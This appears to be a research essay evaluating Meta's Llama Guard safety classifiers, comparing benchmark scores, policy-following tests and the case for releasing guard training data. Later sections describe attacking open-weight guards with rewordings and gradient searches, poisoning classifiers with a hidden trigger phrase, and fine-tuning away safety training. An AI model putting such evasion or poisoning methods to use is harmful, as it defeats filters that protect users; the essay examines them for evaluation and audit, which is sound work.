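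Policies can be more detailed than Meta's. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 conversations with policies written for particular applications. Even the simplest policies average 16 rules. In one example, a chatbot explains how someone may use another person's social media posts but breaks a rule by not making clear that this is general information, not legal advice. Meta's definition doesn't specify whether such a disclaimer matters.

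### What tests on the weights can show

An outsider with the weights can look for weak areas in the finished model, most simply by running it on a labelled test set and reporting the results by category. *Poly-Guard* (2025) does this for 27 rules based on the EU AI Act. The first Llama Guard averaged an F1 of 0.130 and scored zero on five rules. Llama Guard 2 averaged 0.478, with scores from 0.053 to 0.821.

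Based on these scores, neither version would be a reliable filter for the EU AI Act. But neither was trained on a policy based on that law, so the scores aren't evidence that Meta's data covered Meta's own policy poorly. The improvement in Llama Guard 2 could come from its longer taxonomy, its new training examples or the stronger language model it was built on.

#### Pairs on either side of the line

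To test borderline cases, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail. For example, "How can I tell if my friend is hiding cuts?" is a request for help, while answering "How can I hide my cuts from my friend?" may help someone continue to self-harm. The researcher counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right. A model that flags everything would get half the prompts right but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

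*FlexGuard* (2026) tests a different boundary, between mild and serious harm. Annotators sorted prompts and responses into five levels: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four levels. The strict setting counts everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate setting everything above low, and the loose setting only high and extreme. For each setting, the researchers chose the threshold that worked best for Llama Guard 3 8B on separate validation data.

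The table compares the results with those of a filter that flags everything. Such a filter has an F1 of 2s / (1 + s), where s is the share of unsafe items.

| Setting | Unsafe items | F1 if everything is flagged | Llama Guard 3, prompts | Llama Guard 3, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 70.5% |
| Loose | 25% | 40.0% | 56.6% | 69.7% |

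On prompts, Llama Guard 3 did no better than flagging everything in the strict and moderate settings, even with a tuned threshold. It was useful only for separating serious harm from the rest, so its score does little to distinguish benign prompts from mildly harmful ones. It did much better on responses, except in the strict setting. Meta's data may have had few mild cases, but it is just as possible that Meta's labellers marked most of them as safe because the policy allows them.

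#### Deleting or rewriting a category

The third kind of test changes the policy in the model's input:

1. Collect items that violate only one category, such as self-harm, and run the model with the full policy.
2. Run it again with that category deleted.
3. Run it a third time with the category replaced by a rule that allows the content.
4. Do the same with items from other categories, whose verdicts should not change.

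In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Meta, ran a test like this on their own model. With the full policy, the model flagged 84.3% of the items in the tested category. Deleting the category lowered this by only 12.5 percentage points, while explicitly allowing the content lowered it by 70.8 points. A test that only deleted the category would have made the model look almost unable to follow a new policy. Verdicts on other categories changed by 2 to 4 points.

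They did not run this test on Llama Guard, but anyone with the weights could. If Llama Guard kept flagging self-harm after a rule allowed it, its training rows would be overriding the written policy. If it stopped, that would show it can apply the new rule, but not how many self-harm rows Meta had used.

The test also needs a control for changes in wording. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) ran four language models as safety judges on 150 records of AI agents at work. Some verdicts changed even when the rewritten policy had the same meaning, and the most sensitive judge differed between policies. A researcher should therefore try several rewrites that leave the rule unchanged. An effect counts as evidence about the policy only if it is clearly larger than the effect of those rewrites.

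### Do guard models follow a changed policy?

Developers can try to make up for gaps in Llama Guard's training data by describing the missing harm in the policy they include in its input. Recent studies suggest that this works only to a limited extent, so the gaps still matter.

The worst result for Llama Guard 3 comes from *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). Its test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, each with its own policy and a median of ten rules. The rules go well beyond safety. One requires the chatbot to transfer a user to customer service after the user has said "representative" four times, but not before. To test Llama Guard 3, the researchers added a category called "Policy Violations" and explained that breaking any rule counted as unsafe. Llama Guard 3's F1 on DynaBench was 13.1%, compared with an average of 72.1% on six ordinary safety tests.

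An F1 this low means that the model missed more than 90% of the violations, unless most of its flags were also wrong. Other guards with a fixed taxonomy have the same weakness. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught about 2% of DynaBench violations. The reported percentages are consistent with catching 5 and 6 of 267 violations.

DynaBench is a harsh test for a safety classifier because it includes violations, such as transferring someone to customer service too early, that are not harms in the sense Meta's labellers had in mind. Zhang and colleagues describe it as closer to a test of whether a model follows general instructions. Llama Guard 3 also had to treat a long list of rules as one category, which differs from the format of Meta's own policy.

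Llama Guard 3 8B did much better on a test with rules about safety. Jiang and colleagues used CoSApien, which has 200 prompts and different policies for users such as a film producer, a game developer and a public prosecutor. The model reached an F1 of 0.840, slightly above the 0.814 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size. But the score doesn't prove that it followed the new policies, because it could have done well while ignoring them if most of the unsafe responses also violated Meta's policy.

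Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping the conversation the same and changing only how strictly the rule is worded. A model that uses the rule should give a higher unsafe score under the stricter version. Llama Guard 3 did so in 65% of the pairs based on BeaverTails and in 53% of those based on WildGuardMix, the latter barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Even a model that applied every rule perfectly might not have scored 100%, because language models wrote the rules and a manual check of 100 pairs agreed with the intended order in 85%.

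The evidence on images concerns Llama Guard 4. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 265 images with an average of about eight policies each. Nearly every image is acceptable under some of its policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy might allow a nude photograph that a family policy blocks. The main score gives credit only when a model responds correctly to such a change of policy for the same image. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.6 out of 100, and five other specialised guards scored between 3.2 and 10.5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached 50.6, and the researchers' own 7B model, trained on matched pairs of policies, reached 72.1.

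The benchmark also includes cultural taboos and risks to brands, which Meta's taxonomy doesn't list, so Llama Guard 4 may have failed partly because these subjects were new to it. But its near-zero score would be hard to explain if it had adapted well even to nudity and violence, which were not new.

#### Why a new policy may not be enough

*SingGuard* (2026) attributes the problem to training with fixed labels. If bomb-making questions are always labelled unsafe, a classifier can learn to recognise the topic and ignore the policy. Meta tried to prevent this in the first version by deleting violated categories from some inputs and changing the label to safe. Jiang and colleagues point out that this works in only one direction, because no added rule makes a safe example unsafe. A developer who adds a rule against discounts needs the classifier to change its label from safe to unsafe. The policy-flipping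 samples in Llama Guard 2 may have included such cases, but Meta hasn't reported how many.

Training a guard on many policies helps it follow the policy it is given, but not reliably. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and checked whether the guard's verdict changed to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard that Hoover and colleagues had trained on 40,000 different policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary chat model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues did not test Llama Guard.

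Even the strongest models have trouble applying complicated policies. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 identified exactly the right set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules modified others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. A guard could therefore fail such a test without having gaps in its training data.

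Further training can adapt a guard model to a different policy when a new prompt doesn't. In the Llama Guard 2 card, Meta notes that BeaverTails counts milder content as unsafe than its own policy does. After Meta trained the model on BeaverTails data, its F1 on that test rose from 0.736 to 0.852, while its false alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1%. Llama Guard 2 was therefore able to recognise many of the responses it had been passing, but it had learned a narrower definition of unsafe.

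### What anyone can count in open data

Rao and colleagues published counts for the synthetic part of WildGuardMix, and anyone can check them against the rows, so nobody has to infer the dataset's coverage from a classifier's errors. A prompt that appears with two responses counts more than once.

| Category | Training, direct requests | Training, jailbreaks | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information about organisations | 1,801 | 1,264 | 50 |
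| Private information about individuals | 1,008 | 1,527 | 81 |
| Copyright violations | 1,507 | 264 | 31 |
| False or misleading information | 2,647 | 1,437 | 44 |
| Material harm through misinformation | 882 | 600 | 45 |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 3,178 | 3,165 | 76 |
| Violence and physical harm | 2,121 | 780 | 40 |
| Toxic language and hate speech | 1,964 | 1,056 | 41 |
| Sexual content | 1,712 | 444 | 47 |
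| Cyberattacks | 1,149 | 450 | 48 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 1,164 | 1,116 | 60 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 1,658 | 762 | 46 |
| Mental health and over-reliance | 1,231 | 582 | 47 |
| Other harms | 553 | 7,100 | 98 |
| Benign | 11,849 | 20,389 | 945 |

The table shows that WildGuardMix has no separate category for weapons, suicide or specialised advice. It has 1,813 training items on mental health and over-reliance, compared with the first Llama Guard's 89 self-harm prompts, but many of those 1,813 items may concern people who depend too much on a chatbot. More than a third of the harmful jailbreak items are in "other harms", which could include almost anything. Researchers can read or search the rows to see what they cover, which is impossible with Llama Guard's catch-all category.

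The test set has the same small-sample problem as Meta's. If a classifier caught 43 of the 47 mental health prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 80% to 97%.

For borderline cases, WildGuardMix includes harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote to sound alarming. They cover ten types of request that chatbots often misread, such as figures of speech and questions about fictional people. One asks for the social security number of Captain Ahab from *Moby Dick*, and another asks for the safest way to strike a match. These examples teach a classifier not to react to alarming words. They are less useful for deciding how detailed medical advice may be, because that depends on the policy rather than on a misleading word.

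Hoover and colleagues note that Aegis 2.0's fine-grained categories include unauthorised advice, so a researcher can pull out those items and see where the annotators drew the line. The "Needs Caution" labels mark the cases they found ambiguous. But the annotators had to choose as few categories as possible, so they might label a conversation about buying illegal drugs for an overdose with only one of its two harms. Hoover and colleagues also describe both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix as limited to single exchanges, so a classifier could not learn from either how a harmless conversation can become dangerous over several messages.

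## What benchmark scores reveal about hidden data

A defender of Meta's practice could argue that good test scores make it unnecessary to publish Llama Guard's training rows. The argument has three premises:

1. Llama Guard scores well.
2. The tests measure what users need, which is the ability to tell safe content from unsafe.
3. If a model has that ability, nobody would learn anything useful from its training data.

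The argument mostly holds for a company that tests every candidate classifier on its own users' conversations. Published scores support it less, because a benchmark's makers choose its prompts and its policy.

### Meta's internal tests

In 2023, Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 for prompts and 0.953 for responses on Meta's internal test set. Its AUPRC was 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of real users' questions. Outsiders can repeat only the ToxicChat test because Meta's own test set is not public.

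ToxicChat was also harder for the two other tools in the comparison.

| Tool | AUPRC, Meta's internal prompts | AUPRC, ToxicChat | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.626 | 0.319 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.588 | 0.176 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.532 | 0.196 |

None of the three tools had been trained on ToxicChat, and only Llama Guard had been trained on Meta's data. The other two lost about 0.19 on average, so the harder test might explain a little over half of Llama Guard's drop. The remaining 0.13 or so is an estimate of how much Llama Guard gained on Meta's test from familiar prompts and its own policy. The estimate is rough because a loss of 0.1 near the top of the scale doesn't mean the same as one in the middle. Llama Guard still had the highest score of the three on ToxicChat.

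Meta made a new internal test for each later version of Llama Guard and usually ran the previous version on it too. The table gives F1 scores from Meta's paper and model cards.

| Internal test | Version it was made for | Previous version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, responses (2023) | 0.884 | | 0.801 |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 0.915 | 0.665 | 0.796 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, English responses (2024) | 0.939 | 0.877 | 0.805 |
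| Llama Guard 4, English responses (2025) | 0.61 | 0.53 | Not reported |

The first Llama Guard scored 0.884 on its own test but 0.665 on Llama Guard 2's test, with the same weights. In the Llama Guard 2 card on Hugging Face, Meta attributes the low score to the increase from six harm categories to 11. GPT-4's score barely changed between the two tests, so the new test doesn't seem to have been harder in general.

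The card's other figures fit Meta's explanation. The old model flagged only 2.7% of safe items. If between a fifth and a half of the test items were unsafe, its F1 of 0.665 means it caught 51% to 55% of the unsafe ones. A model that had never learned to flag privacy violations or specialised advice would miss unsafe items like this.

But the new test also included items from Meta's Llama 3 safety data, so the source of the conversations had changed along with the categories. Only Meta could separate the two effects, by scoring the old model on the six original categories alone.

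The old model's AUPRC, which covers every threshold, was 0.854 on the new test, much better than you would expect from its F1 at a threshold of 0.5. The two measures can also favour different models. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Reconstructed* that their guard, LLaDA-Guard, has the best average F1 on seven held-out tests but only comes close to the best average AUPRC.

The Llama Guard 3 results are harder to reconcile because two model cards imply different scores. Meta's Llama Guard 3 card reports that the 8B model caught 93% of unsafe English responses and flagged 4% of safe ones. A copy of the Llama Guard 4 card on Hugging Face lists the new model's scores and how much they changed from Llama Guard 3. Subtracting those changes gives Llama Guard 3 a recall of about 65% and a false positive rate of about 14%.

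Part of the difference between Llama Guard 3's two scores must come from a new way of averaging. For Llama Guard 4, Meta gave each of 13 categories equal weight, so a rare category such as elections counts as much as violent crime. Meta doesn't say how much the test items also changed. Llama Guard 3 would seem close to perfect to a reader who saw only the 0.939 and poor to one who saw only the 0.53.

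### Current results from outside Meta

Two recent comparisons cover Llama Guard 3 and 4. Alibaba's Qwen team tested both in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces the team's own guard models. In *TRACE* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 18 guards on prompts, final responses and reasoning traces, the text some chatbots write while working out an answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, with WildGuard for comparison.

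| Source | Material | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | English prompts, seven sets | 79.4 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | English responses, seven sets | 70.7 | 67.5 | 79.9 |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Multilingual responses | 65.8 | 53.4 | 63.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Prompts | 73.1 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Reasoning traces | 63.1 | 50.7 | 59.6 |
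| Wu and colleagues | Final responses | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.9 |

Llama Guard does not seem to score well on these tests. Llama Guard 3 and 4 both score below the average of the 18 guards on all three parts of TRACE. Averages over several test sets also hide a wide range. Llama Guard 3 scored 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 53.8 on ToxicChat.

Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 in every row, although Meta's test put it eight points ahead in English. In the Qwen team's results, it scored lower on 13 of the 14 English sets. Policy mismatch doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the two models share a taxonomy and should lose about equally when a test uses a different one. Llama Guard 4 may have improved on rare categories, which Meta's equal weighting of categories would reward, and gotten worse on common ones. Meta may also have changed what counts as a violation within some categories.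 An outsider would need Meta's internal test set to check either explanation.

ToxicChat scores haven't risen with Meta's internal scores either. In 2024, Rao and colleagues measured an F1 of 61.6 for the first Llama Guard and 47.1 for Llama Guard 2. The Qwen team, which generally followed their set-up, found 53.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 51.3 for Llama Guard 4.

About 57% of TRACE's prompts, 46% of its reasoning traces and 45% of its final responses are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would score roughly 73, 63 and 62. Llama Guard 3 does hardly better than that, except on final responses. Unlike that filter, though, it misses a larger share of unsafe content than the share of safe content it wrongly flags. It would be far more useful than the filter in a product where nearly everyone asks harmless things.

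The test labels may also be wrong or follow a different policy. In TRACE, three large models voted on the labels. TRACE drew its unsafe prompts from one collection and its safe prompts from another, WildChat. WildGuard trained on some WildChat prompts, which may have raised its score on TRACE. Readers can confirm this overlap because WildGuard's training rows are public, but they have no way to check whether Llama Guard also trained on WildChat prompts.

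*CourtGuard* (2026) lists examples of responses that public test sets label safe but that, by its analysis, violate the MLCommons policy. Meta based Llama Guard's current taxonomy on that policy. If Llama Guard correctly flagged one of these responses, the test would count that as a false alarm.

### How much of a score is policy

Meta's 2024 experiment in training Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails is the best evidence that public benchmark scores reflect both a classifier's skill and its policy. The Llama Guard 2 card compares the result with MD-Judge, whose training data already included part of BeaverTails. The table gives the F1 scores and false positive rates from the card. The last two columns are estimates for 1,000 test responses, assuming 57% are unsafe, as in the full BeaverTails-30k.

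| Model | F1 | False positive rate | Caught, of 570 unsafe | Flagged, of 430 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.736 | 0.059 | 347 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 2, trained on BeaverTails | 0.852 | 0.101 | 455 | 43 |
| MD-Judge | 0.849 | 0.098 | 452 | 42 |

The extra training closed Llama Guard 2's gap with MD-Judge. Llama Guard 2 was always able to learn the BeaverTails task, so the original scores would have misled a buyer who read them as a ranking of ability.

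The experiment leaves several things open:

- **Strictness.** The model may have learned where BeaverTails draws the line, or it may simply have become quicker to flag. BeaverTails' own labels define the false alarms here, so a model that had only learned the line better should have made fewer of them. Meta reports no AUPRC for this experiment. To separate the two effects, a researcher could lower the original model's threshold until it also flags 10.1% of safe responses, then compare how many unsafe ones each model catches. The overlap between BeaverTails and Llama Guard's training prompts would complicate the result.
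- **Familiarity.** Training on BeaverTails also gave the model practice on responses from the same chatbot. To isolate the effect of policy, someone would have to relabel those responses under Meta's policy and train a second copy on them. That takes Meta's full labelling guidelines.
- **Side effects.** Meta doesn't report how the retrained model did on its own policy. It may have begun to flag content that Meta allows.
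- **The original labels.** Llama Guard 2 may have passed mild harm because Meta's policy allows it, or because labellers had missed it. In both cases BeaverTails training would raise the score.

#### One model under two policies

The Qwen team's results show how policy affects scores without retraining. Qwen3Guard labels content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives the 8B model's F1 scores on five sets of prompts.

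| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 1.0 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard's test set | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The same model's score rises or falls by up to 15 points depending on how borderline items are handled, so a gap of that size between two guards could come entirely from a difference in strictness.

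Strictness can't fully explain Llama Guard 3's results, however. A lenient guard should do badly on Aegis 1.0 and well on ToxicChat, but Llama Guard 3 trails WildGuard by about 17 points on both. Llama Guard 3 must differ from the test labels in other ways, either because its policy treats certain subjects differently or because it makes real mistakes.

The choice of mode also affects the Qwen team's headline result. The team reports an average of 90.0 for English prompts, but it picked the better mode for each test after seeing the scores. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B.

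The mix of safe and unsafe training examples can also affect how strict a guard is. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, so it passed some borderline items it had previously flagged. (The report's description of the next step reverses the ratios, probably by mistake.) If this is right, two companies could use the same policy and equally accurate labels and still get guards of different strictness. Meta hasn't published the ratio of safe to unsafe examples for Llama Guard 3 or 4, so the apparent policy mismatch in their scores may be partly due to that ratio.

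### The home advantage of open datasets

Makers of open datasets also test their models on data similar to their training data. In 2024, Rao and colleagues reported these F1 scores for prompts in WildGuard's test set.

| Prompts | WildGuard | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 91.7 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 85.5 | 46.1 | 81.6 |
| All | 88.9 | 70.9 | 87.9 |

WildGuard leads Llama Guard 2 by 18 points, mostly because it scores higher on jailbreaks. But Rao and colleagues made the test items the same way as the synthetic training items. They acknowledge that other models might score lower because those models' developers define harm differently.

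WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 is smaller outside its own test set. Rao and colleagues also used five public sets of prompts, one of which, Aegis 1.0, had supplied some of WildGuard's training prompts. On the other four, WildGuard averaged 85.3 and Llama Guard 2 averaged 78.3, though Llama Guard 2 scored higher on OpenAI's moderation set, 76.1 to 72.1. Even on WildGuard's own test set, MD-Judge scored higher than WildGuard on responses, 76.8 to 75.4.

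Comparing two finished guards can't isolate the home advantage, because the guards differ in much more than their data. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) provide a better comparison in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained the same kind of guard, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, separately on three open datasets and tested each version on all three. The scores are F1 for prompts, averaged over three training runs.

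| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuard's test set | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On every test, the guard trained on the matching dataset did best, by 6 to 15 points. The training data accounts for the whole difference, but the datasets differ in size and subject as well as policy.

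The table also suggests that it is fairer to compare Llama Guard with other guards tested on data from outside their own training datasets. Islam and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 8B scored 77.3 on Aegis 2.0, while the guard trained on WildGuardMix scored 82.3. On WildGuard's test set, Llama Guard 3 scored 76.8 and the guard trained on Aegis 2.0 scored 82.9. Llama Guard 3 therefore trails these guards by about 5 points on Aegis 2.0 and 6 on WildGuard's test set, compared with about 11 and 12 points when the comparison is with the guards trained on each benchmark's own data.

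All these models come from the Llama 3.1 8B family, so the base model probably doesn't explain the remaining deficit. Weaker training data could explain it, or the newer guard's different training method. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix may also have policies closer to each other than to Meta's. The guard trained on ToxicChat did only slightly better than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis 2.0, and worse on WildGuard's test set.

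### Testing what the data does

Even a fair and accurate score would leave it unclear which training examples made a guard good or bad. Researchers want to know this partly so that they can improve the next guard. An ablation can help them find out. They remove one part of the training data, train the model again and compare the scores.

Rao and colleagues did this for each main source of WildGuard's data. The table shows how F1 for prompts changed.

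| Data removed | Training items removed | Jailbreaks in WildGuard's test set | All prompts in WildGuard's test set | Average of five public sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Synthetic jailbreaks | 40,356 | 77.1 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Synthetic direct requests | 31,523 | 85.7 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| Real users' prompts | 1,888 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 83.9 |
| Prompts from earlier datasets | 9,491 | 84.5 | 86.8 | 84.8 |

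(The second column adds up the published counts. For direct requests it leaves out the items with complex responses, which may belong to the same group.)

Removing synthetic jailbreaks from the training set lowered the score on jailbreaks by 8.4 points. They made up almost half of the set, so some of the loss could come simply from having less data.

Real users' prompts make up only 2% of the training items, but removing them lowered the score on ToxicChat, which also consists of real users' questions, by 10.3 points. That drop accounts for nearly all of the 2.2-point fall in the average across public benchmarks. The score on WildGuard's own test set fell by just 0.2 points, so a team that used only that test would have concluded that these prompts hardly mattered.

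Removing the prompts that came from earlier datasets from WildGuard's training data cut its average score for judging responses on public tests from 82.4 to 76.4, even though those prompts come without responses. Two of the four public response tests (BeaverTails and SafeRLHF) use Anthropic prompts, as does this part of the training data, so familiar prompts might have helped WildGuard there. But a model trained only to judge responses, using all the data for that task, also scored 76.4, so learning several tasks at once may explain more of the difference. Because the rows are public, another team could remove only the prompts that also occur in BeaverTails and see whether the score falls. It could also repeat each ablation several times, since the paper gives only one score for each and a change of less than a point could be chance.

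Nobody outside Meta can run such an experiment on Llama Guard's data, and guessing the result from its scores is risky. For example, Llama Guard 2 scored 46.1 on jailbreaks, while WildGuard scored 77.1 even when trained without any of its synthetic jailbreaks. A shortage of jailbreak examples may be part of Llama Guard 2's problem, but the ablation gives little reason to think that it explains most of the gap.

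## Reasons to withhold guard data and ways to open part of it

Researchers could answer many of the open questions about Llama Guard by reading its training rows, but publishing the rows might do harm. In the paper on the first version, Inan and colleagues don't explain why Meta released the weights and not the rows. They did consider that someone could misuse the weights by prompting Llama Guard as an ordinary chatbot, which might produce unsafe text because Meta had not given it safety training for that use. Outside contractors tested for such problems for Meta and found no risks beyond those of Llama 2 7B. The paper has no similar discussion of the data, so we can't infer Meta's motive from it. The reasons below could apply to any developer of a guard classifier.

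### Misuse of harmful responses

The dataset for the first version of Llama Guard contains 7,447 unsafe responses, some of which may include working instructions. A guard dataset's thousands of labelled harmful examples could also help someone remove a chatbot's safety training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid safety training almost entirely.

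The best reply is that people can get similar material elsewhere. BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix all contain harmful responses. Ai2 makes users accept terms before they download WildGuardMix, which may put off casual misusers but can't stop someone who lies about their purpose or passes on a copy. The Anthropic prompts in the first version's data were public before Meta used them, so Meta could release its labels for those prompts without publishing any new harmful text.

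The case for withholding is much stronger for some of the rows added in later versions. Llama Guard 2 added categories for indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation. A working recipe for nerve gas would be dangerous in any dataset, and some sexual material about children may be illegal to distribute. But Meta could leave those rows out and still publish the ones about theft or legal advice.

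Harm would be hard to trace to any one guard dataset because similar text is widely available. There is some evidence from other kinds of training data. Casper and colleagues cite two audits that found overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used datasets. This example supports releasing data, because outsiders found the material by inspecting it, but it also supports withholding data, because many people had used the datasets before the material was found.

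### Studying the rows to get past the filter

Attackers might search the training data for subjects with few examples. If they learned that Meta had trained the first version of Llama Guard on only about 67 self-harm prompts, they might look for mistakes on that subject first.

For an open-weight model, though, publishing the training rows would probably give attackers little beyond what they already have. They can privately run Llama Guard on thousands of rewordings and read the exact probability of "unsafe" each time. They can also calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score, and use them to search for a wording that passes. Casper and colleagues describe gradient-based attacks as generally stronger and more efficient than attacks that use only a model's outputs, although some of the best attacks on language models still rely on prompts that people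 write. Keeping the rows secret would protect a classifier more if its weights were secret too.

Test scores are weak evidence that open data does not ruin a classifier. In Young's study, WildGuard caught more of the new harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 8B did, although WildGuard's training data is public and Llama Guard's is not. This doesn't show how well an attacker who had studied WildGuard's data could get past it. A better experiment would give one team of attackers only the weights and another both the weights and the training data, then compare how many harmful prompts each got past the filter in the same amount of time.

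Defenders can use the rows too. Casper and colleagues note that auditors with access to training data can investigate data poisoning, in which someone plants examples that teach a model a hidden weakness. If a few hundred harmful prompts contained the same odd phrase and were all labeled "safe", the finished classifier might pass anything with that phrase. An outsider with only the weights would be unlikely to guess the phrase, but might notice it in the rows.

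### Personal data, licences and commercial value

People sometimes put names, addresses or health problems in their messages to chatbots, so releasing those messages could expose private details. Most or all of the first version's prompts were already public, so releasing them again would expose little. The risk is greater for later versions, because Meta has not fully described where their prompts came from. The Vision model's data probably includes photographs of real people, since Meta had a labelling rule for such images. A developer can remove names and leave out risky images, but an unusual medical history can identify someone even without a name.

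Licences are another obstacle. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, lists privacy law, copyright and trade secrets among the problems of distributing large datasets internationally (*Explaining the concept of Data information*). Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a developer may feel sure of its own right to use some data but be unable to guarantee others the same right, especially in another country.

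Meta could avoid much of this problem by publishing its own labels with pointers to the public prompts. It could also release the responses in the first Llama Guard's training data without another AI company's permission, because its own models generated them. It would still have to check them for copyrighted text.

The data also has commercial value. Meta paid specialists to label the first version's rows, and a rival could train on the result. In *Can you share the training dataset?*, GoominDev asked Meta for the data behind Prompt Guard, another of its safety models, to train other classifiers. Meta already gives away part of this value with the weights, because anyone can label new text with Llama Guard and train on those labels, as PolyGuard's makers did. The original labels would be worth more, since they don't include the model's mistakes. But nobody can train a classifier on agreement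 figures or category counts, so commercial value is a poor reason to withhold those.

Developers have a separate reason to keep an internal test set private. Once it is public, other companies may train on it, deliberately or by accident, which makes it less useful for comparing models. Górski and colleagues, for example, found PL-Guard data in their own training data. This reason doesn't apply to rows that Meta used only for training.

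### What a partial release could answer

Meta could answer some questions without publishing the whole dataset.

| Measure | Question it would help answer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling guidelines | Does a disputed verdict follow Meta's policy? | Labellers may not have followed them |
| Agreement figures | How consistent were the labellers? | They may have agreed on a mistake |
| Counts by category | Which harms have few examples? | Borderline cases may still be missing |
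| Prompt identifiers | Which public prompts did Meta use? | Cover only public sources |
| Hashes of prompts | Does a test contain exact copies? | Miss paraphrases and translations |
| Clean test splits | How well does the model do without the known overlap? | Cover only tests that Meta has checked |
| Labelled random sample | How often are labels wrong, and where does the policy draw the line? | Contains few rows from rare categories |
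| Service for overlap queries | Does a new test contain close matches? | Users must trust the service |
| Confidential audit | Are Meta's answers to the other questions correct? | Readers must trust the auditor |

Releasing the guidelines, agreement figures and counts carries little risk because they need not include any real conversations. Detailed guidelines could show attackers where the policy separates safe from unsafe content, but attackers can already look for that boundary by testing the model. The counts would be more useful if Meta also grouped the rows labeled safe by the type of harm they most resemble.

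Meta could also publish the BeaverTails splits it has already made, so that outsiders could repeat its test of Llama Guard 2 on the same prompts.

#### Identifiers and hashes

Meta could publish the file name and row number of each Anthropic prompt it used. A list of 10,500 row numbers would take less than 100 kilobytes and contain no text from the prompts. Outsiders could then count the overlap with BeaverTails instead of estimating it.

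Hashes could do a similar job for prompts that are not public. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. A check would have three steps:

1. Meta converts each training prompt to lower case, removes extra spaces, hashes the result and publishes the list of hashes.
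2. A researcher does the same with the test prompts.
3. Any hash on both lists indicates a shared prompt.

Hashes of whole prompts miss paraphrases because changing even one word produces a completely different hash. Meta could instead hash every three-word sequence in a prompt, so that similar questions would share many hashes. But outsiders could hash millions of common three-word sequences, see which ones matched, and piece together many of the prompts. Longer sequences are harder to guess but catch fewer paraphrases. Translations would go undetected whether Meta hashed whole prompts or sequences.

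Even if Meta hashes whole prompts, anyone who guesses a prompt can use its hash to confirm the guess. That hardly matters for a question about stealing cars, but it could for a prompt that contains a private person's name and address, so Meta would have to leave such prompts off the list.

#### A sample that Meta does not choose

A random sample would let outsiders estimate how many labels are wrong. If they checked 500 rows against Meta's guidelines and found 30 errors, the estimated error rate would be 6%, with a 95% margin of about 2 points. But a sample of 500 would contain only about three self-harm prompts if they were as rare as in the first version's data. Meta would have to draw an extra sample from each category, and outsiders would have to weight the results by category size to get an overall rate.

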